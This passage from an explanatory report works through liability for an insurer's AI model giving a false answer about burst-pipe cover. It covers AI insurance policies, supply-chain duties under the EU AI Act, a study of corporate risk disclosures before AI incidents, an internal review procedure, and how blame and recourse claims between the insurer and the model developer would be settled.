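Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced a policy for chatbot errors with insurers at Lloyd's of London. To claim for a mistake, a company must also show that the system performed worse than the insurers expected when they first assessed it. The policy could therefore cover errors from a model that deteriorates after an update. It might not cover the burst-pipe answer if the assistant had been giving that answer since the insurers' first tests.

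A company should tell its liability insurer about a false answer before admitting fault or agreeing to pay, since many policies require the insurer's consent. Once the insurer has paid, it normally takes over the company's recourse claim, a right called subrogation. The insurer's claim is no stronger than the company's was, so the developer's standard terms would limit it too.

### Duties along the supply chain under the AI Act

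The AI Act gives providers and deployers different duties. The insurer may be both, because it built the assistant around someone else's model and runs it under its own name.

The developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, it has had to give documentation of a new model's capabilities and limits to the companies that build on it. It has until August 2027 to do the same for models that were on the market before August 2025. This documentation could help either side in a recourse claim. If the developer disclosed that the model tends to rely on outdated documents, it could argue that the insurer knew of the risk. If the developer knew of the problem and left it out, the insurer would have a better claim.

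Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a life insurer that bought a general chatbot and used it to set premiums would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would still have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

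The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them. Like the logging duties, this rule would probably not cover the burst-pipe assistant, but the insurer could ask for similar terms in its own contract.

Fine-tuning seldom makes a company the provider of the model itself. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 generally require the modification to use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. An insurer that trains a large model further on a few thousand of its own conversations would use far less than that.

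These roles determine who must document, test and monitor a system, but not who reimburses whom. An insurer could therefore meet all its duties as a provider and still have no recourse claim.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. In an AI supply chain, the contributors are separate companies, and each may have commercial reasons not to tell the others what it knows.

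Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a company that uses AI may not know about a risk that arose earlier in the chain. The supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential, the supplier may not know either, or the risk may arise only when one company's technology interacts with another's. The burst-pipe answer partly fits the third case, since the old policy, the retriever and the model produced far more errors together than separately. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated company that uses the AI, but also regulate suppliers according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

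Hopkins and colleagues describe how the company that deploys a product can blame the supplier's model, while the supplier blames how the deployer used it. Both explanations can be plausible, especially if the supplier updated the model without the deployer's knowledge and nobody kept good records. The injured person may then go from one support desk to another without finding anyone who will help.

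Their proposal separates four responses to harm. Recourse stops the harm, repair puts things back as they were, reparation compensates the injured person, and prevention keeps the harm from happening again. (This "recourse" is different from a recourse claim, which is about money between companies.) Each response must be possible, and the companies that control the relevant parts must agree to it or be made to accept it. In the burst-pipe case, the insurer can stop the error and compensate the customer on its own, but preventing similar errors may require the developer's cooperation.

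A hypothetical case shows why responsibility can be hard to settle. A supplier updates the software that hospitals use to turn doctors' speech into text. The update improves accuracy overall but makes the software worse at recognising a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors enter patients' records, which another company's program uses to estimate the risk of sepsis, so that program becomes less reliable. Several hospitals stop buying the sepsis program, although its maker changed nothing and may not know that the speech software exists.

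Hopkins and colleagues then consider who could put this right in three kinds of market. If one company makes every part, it can repair them together, but it can also blame the hospital and has little reason to offer compensation. If one company makes all the models but another runs the records system, the records company may notice that an update caused harm. If every part comes from a different supplier, the hospital can switch to another sepsis program, but the new one may rely on the same faulty records. Suing for compensation is easier in this market, provided the hospital can identify the suppliers and explain the failure.

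These are predictions about an invented case, so they don't show how often companies avoid responsibility in practice. They do suggest that buying everything from one company has a drawback as well as a benefit for the insurer. The insurer would have only one company to call, but that company would hold all the evidence about its own mistakes.

### What companies disclosed before 1,901 incidents

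News reports and company filings offer some evidence of which companies become visible when an AI system causes harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which must describe the risks that matter to investors. The incidents include car crashes, privacy violations and scams as well as false statements.

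Claude Opus 5.5 read the incident records and linked articles and identified each incident's type of risk, deployer, provider and upstream provider (the company that supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred). Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on 100 incidents, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. When a second model repeated part of the work, agreement was 0.86–0.92 on the provider but only 0.66–0.84 on the deployer, so the same articles can leave it unclear who was using a system.

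The main analysis covers the 1,901 incidents for which a provider or deployer had made suitable filings both before and after the incident. In 950 of them (50%), no such company disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The risk appeared both before and after in 845 (44.5%), only after in 99, and only before in seven.

Companies that only provided the system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 38% for companies that both provided and deployed it and 24% for those that only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. The mix of companies probably also affects these rates. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk for 93% of its incidents, and it would often count only as a provider because private drivers don't count as deployers.

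These figures exclude upstream providers. When Allmendinger and colleagues included them in a separate check, they added only 53 incidents, and two others changed category. This is weak evidence that component suppliers rarely contribute to harm, because news reports often don't identify whose model a product uses. The study also excludes companies that don't file with the Commission, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

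The test for disclosure was generous, counting Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" as disclosure of the risk behind Bing Chat's invented answers. Such a general statement would do little to prove that a developer foresaw a particular error. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, so an insurer can't expect to learn from filings that its developer's model has made the same mistake elsewhere, and would need a contract requiring the developer to disclose it.

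### A procedure for the internal review

The insurer shouldn't make its customer wait while it argues with the developer. The following procedure keeps her claim separate from the investigation.

1. Name one person to answer the customer. This person corrects the false statement, tells her what the insurer will pay, and has the authority to decide both. She should not have to contact the developer or explain the problem again to another department.

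2. Make a separate finding on cause. Someone who neither built nor approved the assistant should run the tests on the saved system and record which parts contributed, how certain the result is, and which tests nobody could run. The finding should leave out who was careless and who should pay. Suppliers should see the evidence and have a chance to run their own tests.

3. Assign each repair to whoever controls the part, with a deadline. The insurer's staff can remove the old policy and improve the retriever, but only the developer can change the model. Until the repairs are finished, the assistant should pass questions about burst pipes to a member of staff.

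4. Retest the whole system. In the earlier figures, removing the old policy alone still left one answer in ten false. Repairing the retriever as well would reduce the rate to 6%, and replacing the model would bring it to 2%. The test should also include other wordings and questions that the assistant used to answer correctly, in case a repair has broken something.

5. Search for repeats. The logs may show who else received the answer, and the index may hold other superseded policies. If 300 customers had asked the same question since January, about 270 of them would probably have received the false answer. Warning them before their pipes burst would give them time to buy the optional extra, which would cost the insurer far less than paying for their repairs.

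The insurer should also notify the developer and its own liability insurer at the start, because late notice can weaken a claim. It needn't delay the repair for fear of appearing to admit fault. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a claimant from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, although a court may admit the repair as evidence of other things, such as who controlled the index. The review may not have the same protection, so reviewers should write it assuming that the customer's lawyer may read it.

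### Blame and the last person to approve

Some companies investigate failures without assigning personal blame. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a handbook by Google engineers, calls such a review a blameless postmortem. The investigators assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew, then ask why the action made sense at the time and what would prevent the same result. If the employee who left the 2023 policy in the index expects to lose her job, she has a reason to hide that nobody had ever told her to remove old policies.

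The opposite approach looks for the person who broke a rule. It is necessary when someone has acted dishonestly or repeatedly ignored a known danger. A manager who read the January complaint and decided to do nothing should be held responsible even if the company calls its reviews blameless. But disciplining one person can satisfy senior managers while leaving the old policies, the retriever and the testing unchanged.

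Aviation combines the two approaches. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA have generally avoided a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate acts. An insurer could likewise protect staff who report honest mistakes and send evidence of deliberate or reckless conduct to a separate disciplinary process.

The last employee to approve an answer is the one most at risk of unfair blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person nearest to an automated system's failure takes the blame despite having had little control over the system.

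In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. American safety investigators found that the safety driver had been distracted by her phone, but they also criticised Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had done something wrong, but the company had designed a job in which a person had to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours and react within seconds.

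Approving AI answers can be a similar job. An employee who had to approve 400 answers in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each. Reed and colleagues warn that people in this position may stop using their own judgement, and they hold the company responsible for preventing that through training and procedures. In the burst-pipe case, even a careful employee might have approved the answer, because the link led to an official policy that supported it. Before blaming that employee, the people reviewing the case should check whether she had the current policy, enough time to read it, and the authority to stop the answer.

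### Settling the burst-pipe claim

Suppose the customer asked in March, relied on the answer instead of buying the optional extra, and lost $10,000 when a pipe burst in April. The insurer pays her that sum, with the price of the extra already deducted. It removes the 2023 policy from the assistant's index, keeps a copy where staff can find it for old claims, and checks the other policies. It does all this before settling anything with the developer.

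The insurer's recourse claim against the developer would be weak under standard terms like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which do not promise accuracy and leave the customer to judge whether the output suits its purpose. The old document also belonged to the insurer. Even if an arbitrator accepted the Shapley values, the developer's share would be about $2,160, probably less than the arbitration would cost.

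The insurer's claim would be much stronger if the developer had promised that the model would follow the policy in force on the date of the question, and had agreed to indemnify the insurer for losses when it did not. The saved prompt would then be the most important evidence. If it contained both policies and made clear that the 2026 version had replaced the 2023 one, the developer would have broken its promise. It might owe the insurer the full $10,000 or only a share, depending on the wording of the indemnity. If the retriever had sent only the 2023 policy, the model would have had no access to the newer one, and the insurer would probably bear the whole loss even under this stronger contract.
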